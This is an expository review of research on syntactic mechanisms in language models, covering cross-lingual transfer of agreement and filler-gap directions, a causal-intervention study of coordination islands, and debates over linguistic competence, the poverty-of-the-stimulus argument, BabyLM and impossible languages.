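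The filler-gap results are compatible with the absence of general syntax units. A direction can be spread across thousands of units, each contributing a little, so two phenomena could share a direction without having many of the same units in their top 1%. A unit that responds to an error at the end of a sentence may also play no role in carrying information about a filler to its verb.

### From one language to another

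In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues applied the transfer test to 15 languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They learned a direction that changes "is" to "are" after English subjects such as "The man near the cabinet", then used it on Italian sentences to see whether "è" changed to "sono". They also tested gender agreement in pronouns ("James lied because he") and filler-gap dependencies, using embedded questions with an object gap. Not every language has each phenomenon in a suitable form, so they tested number agreement in 12 languages, pronouns in 13 and filler-gap dependencies in 7 European languages.

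The four models were mGPT and Tiny Aya, which were designed to be multilingual, and two small Llama 3.2 models. All four did well on the test sentences, with at least 90% accuracy on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and phenomenon.

Directions transferred between languages for all three phenomena in all four models. The effect was significantly stronger than on two controls: sentences that tested one of the other phenomena, and the original sentences with arbitrary expected words such as "dog" and "run".

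A third control replaced the expected words with new grammatical ones, such as "has" and "have" for "is" and "are". For number agreement, transfer across languages was still significantly stronger than on arbitrary labels in every model and at every position. For filler-gap dependencies, it was significantly stronger in only four of twelve comparisons, three of them at the verb. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues point out that filler-gap dependencies were tested in the fewest languages. They also divide each score by the score within the original language, which is very high for filler-gap sentences, so transfer looks smaller. Both explanations are reasonable, but the evidence for a shared filler-gap direction across languages is still considerably weaker than the evidence for number.

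### Similar languages share more

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax, at every position and for every phenomenon. The researchers measured similarity with a database of grammatical features. Each additional standard deviation of distance between two languages lowered the odds score by about 0.3 to 0.6 for the two kinds of agreement and by 0.5 to 1.0 for filler-gap dependencies. Language family explained less. Transfer within a family was stronger for agreement at some positions, but not significantly stronger for filler-gap dependencies at any position. Smaller models did not share more than larger ones, although the researchers had expected them to because smaller models have fewer parameters.

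Languages that transferred well to others also tended to receive strong transfer, so Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues call them hubs. The English constructions had instead divided into sources and sinks. The table gives the correlations for mGPT, the only one of the four models with public training data.

| | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing and incoming transfer | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
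| Hub score and similarity to the other languages | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hub score and amount of training text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The researchers conclude that similarity matters more than the amount of text, but caution that their samples of languages are small. With seven languages, even a correlation of 0.75 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. For pronouns, the amount of text is also strongly correlated with the hub score, so its role there is unclear.

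The directions might encode translations, such as the fact that "man" and "uomo" mean the same, instead of an abstract property like singular. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues give two arguments against this. First, the directions also work with new expected words. But only the predictions change, and the subjects are still translations of one another. Second, they argue that transfer would not depend on syntactic similarity if the directions encoded translations. This argument is also weakened by their finding that languages with similar syntax share more related words and more tokens, since they did not have enough data to separate these influences. Directions did transfer between languages with different scripts, so some sharing must go beyond common spelling. A stricter test would be to learn the direction from one set of nouns and apply it to nouns in the other language that are not translations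 of them.

Other methods partly support the role of similarity. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared subject-verb agreement in 57 languages using Gemma 3 and found that languages with similar syntax shared more units. In a set of 90 languages, overlap ranged from none, as between Tamil and Breton, to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. English agreement units overlapped by 10% with Russian ones and by 2% with Chinese ones, much less than the units for different agreement phenomena overlap within one language.

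*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports a more mixed result for seventeen languages. Probes trained to detect agreement errors in one language were less accurate on languages that were syntactically more distant, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered pairs. Steering the model's internal states also worked across languages, but its benefit did not vary with distance in the same way. The experiment used a different model, XGLM, and a different intervention, so it does not refute the August result. It does show that how a probe transfers between languages poorly predicts an intervention's effects, and that the link between distance and causal transfer may depend on the method.

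### Which kind of sharing the evidence supports

Number agreement across languages is the strongest case for a shared direction. In all four models, the direction passed the tests with arbitrary labels, other phenomena and new verbs. The direction for English filler-gap constructions passed a demanding control for the expected words, but it depended on animacy, and similar directions failed on a new vocabulary. The model may therefore have related directions for different kinds of filler, similar enough that one can partly substitute for another.

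The evidence for shared heads holds up better when the words change, and it extends to other models and to a few natural sentences. It supports a common route from the filler to the verb, but patching a head's whole output does not show whether the head sends the same signal in a cleft as in a question. The gains on unrelated parts of BLiMP also suggest that these heads do more than link fillers to gaps.

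None of these studies traced a complete circuit for each of two constructions and compared them step by step. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues explain why a shared direction is not enough to show a shared mechanism. Arabic has a dual form for two things as well as a singular and a plural, so a direction for number learned from English could partly work in Arabic but miss the dual. Similar circuits can also develop in models that share no parameters. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained separately on two languages developed overlapping circuits for predicting the name that is not repeated. The resemblance must have come from similar training or from the task itself.

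Removing a mechanism would be a more direct test of whether two constructions depend on it. Researchers could remove the direction learned from questions and measure whether the model still predicts gaps in clefts and relative clauses. They could remove a random direction for comparison. Predictions should get worse for all three constructions if they depend on the same direction, but mostly for questions if the constructions merely resemble one another.

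## Coordination islands studied with all three methods

"I know what she looked down and saw" is an ordinary English sentence, but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. The two appear to have the same structure, with "what" as the object of the second verb and no gap in the first half of the coordination, so a rule that excludes the second sentence should also exclude the first.

John Robert Ross proposed the Coordinate Structure Constraint in 1967. It prohibits moving a conjunct (one of the coordinated phrases), or anything inside it, out of the coordination, except in across-the-board movement, where every conjunct has a gap. Ross already knew of other exceptions, such as "Here's the whiskey which I went to the store and bought".

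In *Causal Drawbridges* (April 2026), Boguraev and Mahowald used language models to investigate what separates the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones. They compared the models' surprisals with human ratings, looked for the internal directions behind the predictions, and then used text from old books to interpret one of them.

### The human ratings

The ratings come from *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, by Fergus, Belluck and colleagues. They wrote 46 sentences with two coordinated verb phrases, such as "She woke up and thought of a great solution", and turned each into a question about the second object ("What did she wake up and think of?"). The study had 442 participants across all its tasks, and about 20 of them rated each question on a seven-point scale.

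Fergus and colleagues argue that people accept these questions to the extent that the two phrases describe one complex event. A question makes one thing prominent, which conflicts with the equal weight that a list gives two separate events. To test this, they asked other participants whether each original sentence described one event or two.

They also used a less direct measure based on negation. English speakers usually use "or" to deny two separate habits, as in "She doesn't like to drink gin or eat steak", but they can use "and" to deny a single event, as in "She didn't wake up and think of a great solution". Both measures predicted the ratings of the questions but not those of the original sentences, and the two measures correlated at 0.77.

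Ratings were also higher when the first verb was intransitive (had no object), as it was in 18 of the 46 sentences. Fergus and colleagues could not statistically separate this effect from the others because their models failed to converge with more than one factor.

Boguraev and Mahowald kept 33 of the 46 items. They dropped questions with a word other than "what" and those that continue after the gap, because a left-to-right model cannot use later words to predict the gap. They also changed direct questions into embedded ones, which are easier to match with a sentence that has no filler. "What did she bake cookies and win?" became "I know what she baked cookies and won", paired with "I know that she baked cookies and won". They could generate hundreds of pairs from each template by varying the subject and the opening words. Nobody rated the new versions, so Boguraev and Mahowald assume that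 the original ratings still apply.

### Comparing surprisal with the ratings

The first experiment covered 25 models from five families, with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. For each template, the researchers averaged the wh-licensing score over 400 pairs. This score is high when "what" raises the probability that a model assigns to a gap. The correlation between these averages and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across models, so the scores account for 29% to 64% of the variation in the ratings.

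| Coordination | Human rating (1 to 7) | GPT-2 | Pythia 410M | Qwen2 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| sat back and enjoyed | 5.00 | 5.99 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

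These six examples come from a set of 16 clear cases, eight good and eight bad, that the researchers chose partly because people and models agreed on them. Within each group of eight, the agreement is much less clear. Among the good cases, the correlation with people's ratings is about 0.67 for Pythia, 0.49 for Qwen2 and 0.09 for GPT-2. Among the bad cases, it is about zero for GPT-2 and Qwen2 and negative for Pythia. This is to be expected, because the ratings within each group are close together and each is an average over only about 20 people. With eight items, even 0.67 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The other 17 items include the intermediate cases, so they are a better test of whether models match the gradual differences in people's ratings.

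The researchers also compared the four best and four worst items. After "that", the models consistently preferred an object to a gap in both groups, as they should. After "what", most models preferred the gap in the good coordinations but preferred it much less often in the bad ones. The bad coordinations therefore cause difficulty only when there is a filler.

### Applying a direction from ordinary questions

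For the remaining experiments, Boguraev and Mahowald used the three models in the table. They first used DAS to learn directions for patching from questions without coordination, such as "I saw what she got", and their counterparts, such as "I saw that she got the …". They then tried these directions on coordinations such as "I saw what she went back and got". Patching had a larger effect on coordinations with higher wh-licensing scores. They conclude that the models use their ordinary filler-gap mechanism for coordinations too, and that unacceptable coordinations block it to varying degrees.

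The evidence for a shared mechanism is better than the evidence for blocking, because the two measures are closely related. The wh-licensing score is the change in the log odds of a gap when "that" becomes "what". The odds score is the change in the same log odds when a patch replaces part of the "that" vector with part of the "what" vector. If the patch transferred everything the model knows about the filler, the two scores would be equal, as in this example with invented odds:

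| | Odds of a gap after "that" | Odds of a gap after "what" | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good coordination | 1 to 50 | 20 to 1 | ln 1,000 = 6.9 |
| Bad coordination | 1 to 50 | 1 to 25 | ln 2 = 0.7 |

Any direction that carries the filler faithfully should therefore have a weak effect where "what" itself has a weak effect. The effect of directions learned from ordinary questions in the good coordinations is more informative, because they would have had little effect there if the models handled those sentences by a separate mechanism. The weak effect in bad coordinations fits active blocking, but it would also occur if the filler's information reached the second verb and later layers made little use of it.

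The researchers also trained separate directions on the outputs of the attention heads and on the MLP activations. The attention heads had strong effects at earlier points than the MLPs, as expected if the MLPs process information that attention has moved.

### Turning a bad coordination into a good one

In the third experiment, both sentences contained "what" and only the coordination differed:

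- Source: I saw what she looked down and saw → .
- Base: I saw what she baked cookies and won → the

The researchers were looking for a mechanism they call a drawbridge, which would either let the filler connect to the gap or cut it off. They trained a direction so that patching along it from the source sentence made the model predict a full stop in the base sentence. In each of five runs, they trained on some of the 16 clear cases and held out the rest. The patches also worked on the held-out cases.

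DAS usually learns from swaps both ways, but here the researchers patched only from good coordinations into bad ones, because a bad coordination has no correct continuation to use as a training target. This makes the task easier to solve trivially, since a direction that only made full stops more likely would also do well.

To test whether the direction captured degrees of acceptability, they used the dot product to measure the position of all 33 coordinations along it. These positions correlated strongly with the models' wh-licensing scores, and also with the human ratings, which were used in training only to choose the 16 cases.

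That correlation includes the 16 clear cases, which makes it look stronger than it is. Suppose the direction puts those 16 at its two ends and scatters the other 17 evenly in between, regardless of their scores. If the scores of the 17 are also spread evenly between the extremes, the correlation over all 33 cases is still about 0.74. To show that the direction orders the intermediate cases, the researchers would need to report the correlation for those 17 alone.

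Boguraev and Mahowald had predicted that the mechanism would appear mainly at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether "what" can be that verb's object, but patches had some effect from the first verb onward. In GPT-2 they worked well from the word after the first verb to the end of the sentence, while in Pythia and Qwen2 they were weak until the last position.

The likely reason is that good coordinations tend to begin with verbs such as "went", "came" and "woke", and bad ones with verbs such as "baked" and "picked". To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on GloVe vectors, an older type of word vector that is the same in every sentence. They trained it on 15 of the 16 clear cases and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this so that each case was tested once. It was right 75% of the time using only the first verb, and 100% of the time using the average vector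 of the first phrase. The words before "and" are therefore enough to separate the clear cases, without any information about fillers, gaps or the second verb.

### Projecting book text onto the direction

A direction is a list of numbers, so the researchers ran a fourth experiment to find out what it represents. They cut books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into snippets of eight tokens and selected 100,000 at random. They ran GPT-2 on each snippet and took the layer 6 output vector at the position where the test sentences have "and". They then measured where this vector lay along a direction from the third experiment, and averaged the results over the five training runs. The snippets at the two ends should suggest what the direction distinguishes.

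| Near the good coordinations | Near the bad coordinations |
|---|---|
| he had crept up **and** stolen | we offer you meat **and** bread |
| men look up **and** see | the groom's books **and** papers |
| we sat down **to** make | no wife **nor** child |
| hands reached down **to** catch | a stool **or** two |

On one side, "and" often links stages of a single event, and it appears alongside "to" when "to" introduces a purpose. On the other side, "and" lists things, alongside "or", "nor" and commas. Boguraev and Mahowald therefore hypothesize that "and" is represented as expressing a relation between events in coordinations that allow extraction, and as merely conjoining in those that do not.

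Many of the snippets fit this interpretation poorly. The 75 most extreme snippets on the "good" side include set phrases such as "back and forth", "to and fro" and "round and round", which do not describe stages of an event, and fragments of copyright records, such as "© 30Aug50".

The set phrases fit a simpler explanation, that the direction records only what kind of word comes just before "and". In seven of the eight good training cases, that word is an adverb or particle such as "down", "home" or "back". The eighth, "drove to the market and bought", has a noun there. In all eight bad cases, it is a noun or similar word, such as "cookies", "dinner" or "painting". A direction that recorded only this difference would put "back and forth" close to "looked down and saw", and "meat and bread" close to "baked cookies and won". More good cases with a noun before "and" would help separate the two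 explanations.

The researchers call this analysis qualitative and noisy, and say they cannot rule out surface properties such as transitivity as an explanation. In the 16 training cases, all eight good coordinations have an intransitive first verb, and all eight bad ones have a first verb with an object. The result also comes from one position in one layer of one small model. The researchers have published the snippets and values for the other positions and models, so others can check whether the same contrast appears there.

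### Older explanations of the exceptions

Ross thought that the exceptions were not real coordinations. He derived "went to the store and bought" from the same underlying structure as "went to the store to buy", so the constraint would not apply. GPT-2's grouping of "and" with "to" resembles this idea. Chaves, in *On the Grammar of Extraction and Coordination*, reviews several objections to Ross's account. A speaker can add "but the clerk persuaded me to buy something else" to "I went to the store to buy some whiskey" but not to "I went to the store and bought some whiskey", so the two sentences differ in meaning. The exceptions can also have more than two conjuncts, like other coordinations. Unlike a purpose clause, the second conjunct cannot move to the front of the sentence.

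Kehler, in *Coherence, Reference, and the Theory of Grammar*, explains the exceptions by how the two parts relate in meaning. The parts may be parallel, describe successive stages of an event, or describe a cause and its effect. Both parts must have a gap only when they are parallel, because only then must the displaced phrase be relevant to both. "What she hates art and loves" is bad because hating art and loving something are parallel, and "what" is connected only to "loves". The snippets fit this division fairly well too. Chaves objects that Kehler does not spell out how people infer these relations.

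The new hypothesis differs from Ross's account by making the distinction a matter of degree and of meaning instead of syntactic structure, and from Kehler's by locating it in the word "and". Chaves had already argued that "and" has several distinct meanings. One argument compares sentences like "If the king has died and a republic has been declared, Tom will be content" with versions that reverse the two events. The reversal can change whether the sentence is true, so the order seems to be part of what "and" means there. Boguraev and Mahowald add the claim that the difference is graded, along with a way to look for it inside a model.

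Their evidence does not yet distinguish Kehler's account from a difference in the word itself. GPT-2's vector at "and" contains information from all the preceding words, so it would differ between "looked down and" and "baked cookies and" even if "and" had only one meaning. GPT-2 has also not yet processed the second verb at that point, so the vector is the same whether "She bought a stamp and" continues with "mailed a letter", which completes a single errand, or "watered a plant", which is a separate activity. The vector can therefore represent an expectation about how the two phrases will be related, but not the actual relation.

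### What transitivity explains in people

Fergus and Goldberg tested the role of transitivity in *Combined Constructions Must be Compatible*, using a larger set of 96 sentences and 615 participants, and this time they could include several factors in one statistical model. Questions still received higher ratings if people regarded the coordination as a single event, even after controlling for transitivity and how common the first phrase was. Ratings relative to the original sentences were about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher for each standard deviation increase in the single-event measures. An intransitive first verb was associated with a larger increase, of about one point.

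They also changed the context while keeping the question the same. Before rating a question such as "What did the team win a prize and eat to celebrate?", participants read a sentence such as "The team didn't win a prize and eat PIZZA to celebrate". Compared with no emphasis, capitalizing the word that "what" replaces (here, "pizza") raised the rating by 0.25 points, and capitalizing a word in the first phrase lowered it by 0.31. Transitivity cannot explain these differences because the questions were identical.

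Transitivity therefore strongly influences people's judgments, but it is not the only influence. This makes an event-based explanation of those judgments more plausible, but it does not show what GPT-2's direction represents or that people have two versions of "and".

### An experiment that could test the hypothesis

Boguraev and Mahowald suggest two kinds of experiment with people. An eye-tracking study could measure whether the first phrase already affects readers' expectations about a gap. Another study could use priming, the effect where people process something more easily after encountering something similar, to test whether they process "went out and got" more like "riding up to him", one of the snippets on the "good" side, than like "drank whiskey and ate".

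Those examples still differ in transitivity, so a better priming study would keep the first phrase the same. Participants could read one of these sentences:

| First sentence | Relation | Contains "and"? |
|---|---|---|
| She bought a stamp and mailed a letter. | stages of one event | yes |
| She bought a stamp and watered a plant. | separate events | yes |
| She bought a stamp. Then she mailed a letter. | stages of one event | no |

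They would then read a sentence with an unrelated purpose clause, such as "He opened the window to cool the room", while the experimenter timed them. If the "and" that links stages of an event resembles "to", they should read "to cool the room" faster after the first sentence than after the second. The third sentence tests whether "and" matters. If it speeds up reading as much as the first, the relation between the events is enough to explain the effect, as Kehler's account would suggest. A larger effect after the first sentence would support a difference in "and" itself.

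## From model results to claims about linguistic competence

Researchers draw two inferences from results like those on coordination. They infer from a model's behavior that it knows some grammar, and they infer something about people from the model, usually about what children must be born with. Either inference can be wrong when the other is right. A model may have learned English grammar very well, but from so much text that we can infer little about children from it. A much smaller model with patchy grammar could still show that children need no innate knowledge to learn one particular rule.

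### Competence in a system that predicts text

Linguists infer a speaker's competence mostly from acceptability judgments, after allowing for other influences such as memory and plausibility. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) propose treating models the same way. If a model's preferences in controlled comparisons follow a rule, they think the rule can describe the model's competence even though the model is not a brain.

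A model's success on familiar kinds of sentence is weak evidence of linguistic competence, because a shallower regularity may explain it equally well. Futrell and Mahowald describe a stricter test by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which every subject stood directly next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table", so making the verb agree with the nearest noun would have worked throughout training. On new sentences where a noun came between subject and verb, the models still favored agreement with the subject.

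It is less clear what such a rule corresponds to inside a network, where many untidy processes may produce the behavior. Futrell and Mahowald answer with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls an abstraction a "real pattern" if it makes prediction simple. Aliens who tracked every atom in a person's body might predict a walk to the coffee shop, but without the idea that people want coffee, they would need a separate, enormous calculation for each customer. "Grammatical subject" could be real in the same sense, in a network or a brain, even if no single component stores it.

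On this view, competence comes in degrees, and a model has more of it when the pattern holds across a wider range of sentences. The standard is permissive, but it still excludes a model that gets agreement right only in sentences like those it was trained on.

### The skeptical case

Danny Fox and Roni Katzir require more than a pattern in behavior as evidence of linguistic competence. In the central passage of their 2024 article, which Müller (2025) quotes in *Large Language Models*, they write that the best theories of human language distinguish competence from performance and correctness from likelihood. They add that these theories include separate modules, the grouping of words into phrases, and entailment between sentences. They conclude that language models do not come close to capturing these properties.

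Their point about likelihood is the easiest to test, and the probes by Wang and colleagues and by Li and Kim are already evidence against it. The distinction is present in a model's internal vectors, though neither study showed that it affects the text the model produces.

Müller, who is skeptical of treating models as theories, also thinks that the list of properties excludes too many theories. If a theory had to include everything on the list, usage-based construction grammar would not count as a scientific theory, because it rejects the distinction between competence and performance. Neither would some respectable theories that link words directly without grouping them into phrases.

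*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues, more sweepingly, that human language is a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way from these models. In their reply to the published commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald answer arguments of this kind by pointing to probabilistic grammars, which both assign probabilities to strings and build hierarchical structures. This removes a reason to think that models could not have grammatical competence, but leaves open whether a given model does.

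### Graded and item-specific knowledge

Much of the linguistic structure that researchers find in models is a matter of degree. Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues found that BERT represents some grammatical subjects as clearer cases than others. The subject of an active transitive verb, for example, is a clearer case than the subject of a passive. The filler-gap directions in Pythia worked less well when the filler changed from living to nonliving. Futrell and Mahowald think such findings favor usage-based theories, in which grammar emerges from patterns of use. Someone who defines grammar as a set of categorical rules could take the same findings as evidence that the models have no grammar.

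Graded behavior alone cannot settle whether a model has linguistic competence, because people's behavior is graded too. In agreement tests with a distracting noun, people produce the right verb form about 85% of the time. Linguists usually attribute such errors to performance, and it would be arbitrary to rule out the same explanation for models.

Comparisons are more revealing when people make categorical judgments and models don't. In one of the commentaries, Bjarki Ármannsson, Iris Edda Nowenstein and Einar Freyr Sigurðsson describe a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others fell below chance, often because they made the adjective agree with the wrong noun. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million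 words, while the largest Icelandic corpus online has about 2.6 billion. The researchers searched that corpus and found no exceptions to the pattern.

The models date from 2024, and because the test collected judgments, part of the failure may come from the task. But a learner of rules should do best on a rule that has no exceptions and plenty of examples. It is therefore safer to make claims about competence in one phenomenon in one language than in "grammar" as a whole.

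### When internal evidence is necessary

People credit one another with grammar without looking inside anyone's head. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, adds that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can judge sentences explicitly. A model's failure to answer questions about grammar therefore cannot show that it lacks competence. Such questions can also be odd. Futrell and Mahowald describe a study that introduced "glart" as a word for a group of aliens and for the act of pleasing, then asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure of the answer.

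Behavior is better evidence about people than about models, however, because speakers are known to have similar brains and learning histories. Two models could give the same answers for very different reasons. Behavioral tests on new kinds of sentences are enough to support the claim that a model's predictions respect a grammatical distinction, but a claim about how the model does so requires causal interventions.

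We can learn more from a positive result than from a negative one. Futrell and Mahowald imagine finding a neuron that is active exactly when one word c-commands another, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree that many grammatical rules mention. The discovery would show that the relation helps to predict English and that a network can learn it with little built-in knowledge of language. Failing to find such a neuron would show much less, because the method might be unsuitable, the model might predict English without the relation, or people might use language without it too.

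They expect no real experiment to be so clean, and think that demanding an exact circuit would rule out brains as well. That seems right, but loose standards can make structure seem to be present when it is not, as with the gender rule that Sutter and colleagues "found" in Pythia.

### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The inference from models to people mostly concerns an argument of Chomsky's about how children learn. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, describe its main steps, which can be set out as premises:

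1. The speech children hear is compatible with many different grammars.
2. Children nevertheless settle on the same complex rules within a few years.
3. Something besides the speech must therefore guide their choice.
4. Only innate constraints that are specific to language could guide it well enough.

It follows that children are born with such constraints, which Chomsky called Universal Grammar.

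The standard example is the yes/no question. To turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?", a child could move either the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause to the front. The two rules give different results only when another "is" comes before the one in the main clause. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", moving the first "is" gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Chomsky held that children choose the main-clause rule, which depends on sentence structure, without hearing the examples that would distinguish it from the other.

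Müller replies that nobody has carried out the argument properly. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed the claim that the decisive examples are missing from what children hear. Rens Bod showed in 2009 that a program could learn to form the questions correctly without those examples, from the frequencies of pieces of sentence trees.

Futrell and Mahowald accept the first three premises. Any finite dataset is consistent with many hypotheses, so every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. They reject the fourth premise, that this bias must consist of hard constraints specific to language.

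### The existence-proof reply

Language models seem to be a counterexample to that premise. *Language Is More Than Text* (2023) quotes Pablo Contreras Kallens and colleagues, who infer from the models' success that people can acquire grammatical language "without the need for a built-in grammar". *Language Is More Than Text* takes its title from a doubt about how much such text-based evidence can show.

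Ben Ambridge makes the same case in a commentary, although he would uninvent the technology if he could. In 1979 Steven Pinker mocked learners that rely on which words occur together. After encountering "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits", such a learner would produce *"must rabbits". Critics of this approach challenged its supporters to build a learner that avoided such mistakes without starting from rules and categories, and Ambridge thinks that language models meet the challenge.

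A single success can refute a claim that something is impossible. But a model would refute the fourth premise only if it started without language-specific constraints, learned from evidence no richer than a child's, and mastered the constructions that the argument is about.

The large commercial models fail the second condition by a wide margin. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, note that people learn from several orders of magnitude less data. Steven Piantadosi, a prominent advocate of the models' importance for linguistics, puts the difference at a factor of at least a few thousand. Such models can show that a learner without built-in grammar can acquire a great deal of grammar from some amount of text, but not that a child's experience would be enough.

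### Models trained on a child's amount of language

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, addresses this problem by limiting training text to 10 or 100 million words. In September 2026 Bazin and colleagues compared the best entries with models from related studies. GPT-BERT, which did best on BLiMP, is trained to predict both masked words and next words. PoSH-Bench is a set of minimal pairs for constructions used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments.

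| Model | Words in the training text | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | BLiMP | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | BLiMP | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | BLiMP | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | PoSH-Bench | 65% |

The best model comes close to the 88.6% that individual people score on BLiMP, but models do worse on harder constructions. GPT-2 scored barely above chance on question formation at every training set size up to 50 million words, whatever the content of the text. Bazin and colleagues estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when they process syntax much as adults do. Models also fail on the parasitic gaps that Lan and colleagues tested. Desai and Nair found filler-gap directions in a BabyLM model, but these became strong only after the model had trained on far more language than an 18-month-old has heard.

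The training also didn't closely resemble a child's experience of language. Most of the models went through their text between three and ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words could process a billion in total. Only about 10% of the words in GPT-BERT's training text came from speech to children, and a winning entry in the third challenge used no such speech.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models have not refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus and have not shown that innate grammar is necessary. Both conclusions are well supported. But they overstate the evidence in saying that models systematically prefer superficial rules to structural ones, since the winner of the first challenge showed a weak preference for structural rules. Their evidence on the hardest constructions also comes from GPT-2 and similar models, not from the hybrid models that do best on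 BLiMP.

Bazin and colleagues also argue that models don't learn as infants do, because speech to children should otherwise help them. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia text. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for their first conclusion, since another study in their survey found that child-oriented text did help, and many of the comparisons involve models of different designs. They also grant that researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them. Transcripts leave out tone of voice, gestures and the objects under discussion, which may be much of what makes speech useful.

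Language models' failure to learn from small amounts of text does not show that what they lack is innate grammar. According to Futrell and Mahowald, networks designed to build sentence trees learn somewhat more from the same text, but remain far less efficient than children. Müller emphasizes instead that the models lack any connection to the world, and cites Wolfgang Klein's remark that nobody could learn Chinese by sitting in a room while loudspeakers played it.

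### The biases a network starts with

A network without built-in grammar is still biased toward some solutions. As large networks grow past the size at which they could memorize all their data, they often generalize better again, apparently because training favors simple solutions. This contradicts the traditional expectation that a flexible learner would memorize its data unless something restricted the hypotheses it could consider. Futrell and Mahowald call the tendency toward simple solutions a soft bias, as opposed to a hard limit on what a learner can represent.

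They identify two soft biases that may suit human language. The first is toward locality, which means that words that predict each other tend to be close together, like "brown" and "box" in "big brown box". Training on next-word prediction seems to encourage this. The second is toward functions whose output does not flip with every small change in the input. A rule that a word is well formed only if it contains an odd number of some sound would go against this bias, and no known language has such a rule. A transformer could represent the rule but is unlikely to learn it, because a slight change in the parameters would destroy it.

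In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 has biases that help it learn human language. They trained it on English and on altered versions of English that no human language resembles. In one version, a fixed procedure shuffled the words, and in another, a marker had to appear exactly four tokens after the verb. The model learned real English faster than any of the altered versions. This result counts against the objection that neural networks can learn any pattern equally well.

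The result has been challenged. Futrell, who took part in the study, acknowledges later reports of impossible languages that models seem to learn more easily than real ones, and mentions Tim Hunter's criticism that the comparison did not properly isolate hierarchical structure. He summarizes the models' biases as partly matching human language, but more weakly than people's do. People are an imperfect benchmark, since participants in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

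The existence-proof reply still holds despite these biases, because locality and simplicity help with many tasks besides language. But it becomes the more modest claim that general biases of the right kind may be enough for learning language. Researchers still need to find out what those biases are and whether children share them.

### Success by other means

A model must work as a person does to explain how people learn language, but not to serve as an existence proof. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* itself cautions that models learn and generate language through fundamentally different processes from people.

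Futrell and Mahowald still have a reason to expect some resemblance. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that a problem with many competing demands has few solutions, so different systems that solve it are likely to converge. Their main precedent is vision, where networks trained to recognize objects developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, though nobody had designed them to.

Philip Resnik's commentary doubts that findings about models carry over to people. He imagines aliens who learn to write from all the text ever produced, and asks why their brains should work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could examine. That is true, but the scientists would learn what hunting requires, and they would be wrong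 to conclude that dolphins sense electric fields. Only experiments on people can establish that people and models share a mechanism.

### Whether a model is a theory

Some researchers go further and treat the models themselves as theories of language. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi argues that they are genuine theories, with representations of syntax and meaning, and that their success undermines almost every strong claim that language is innate. Hao (2025) quotes him as saying that this success "is a failure for generative theories".

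Ambridge and Blything (2024) defend the claim in their title, *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, by testing whether models capture the fact that verbs such as "laugh" can't be used to mean "make someone laugh". They asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to rate sentences like *"Someone laughed the man" and alternatives like "Someone made the man laugh" on a five-point scale. The model's preference between the two forms of each verb correlated with that of human raters at 0.92. They then gave a related model three invented verbs for particular ways of laughing, falling and disappearing, and it favored the "made" version by about 75 to 25.

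They say that a good theory explains known facts and makes testable predictions about new ones, using concepts such as "force" that get their meaning from the theory. The model predicts how acceptable a particular sentence will be, which theories of verbs stated in words do not. They answer the complaint that nobody knows what the model is doing by saying that its code specifies everything and that a theory need not be easy to understand.

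Müller thinks this confuses the code with the trained network. The code describes how a network learns, but what the network learns depends on its training text. He asks readers to imagine a perfect replica of someone's brain. It would judge sentences exactly as that person does, but linguists would still have to find out how it did so.

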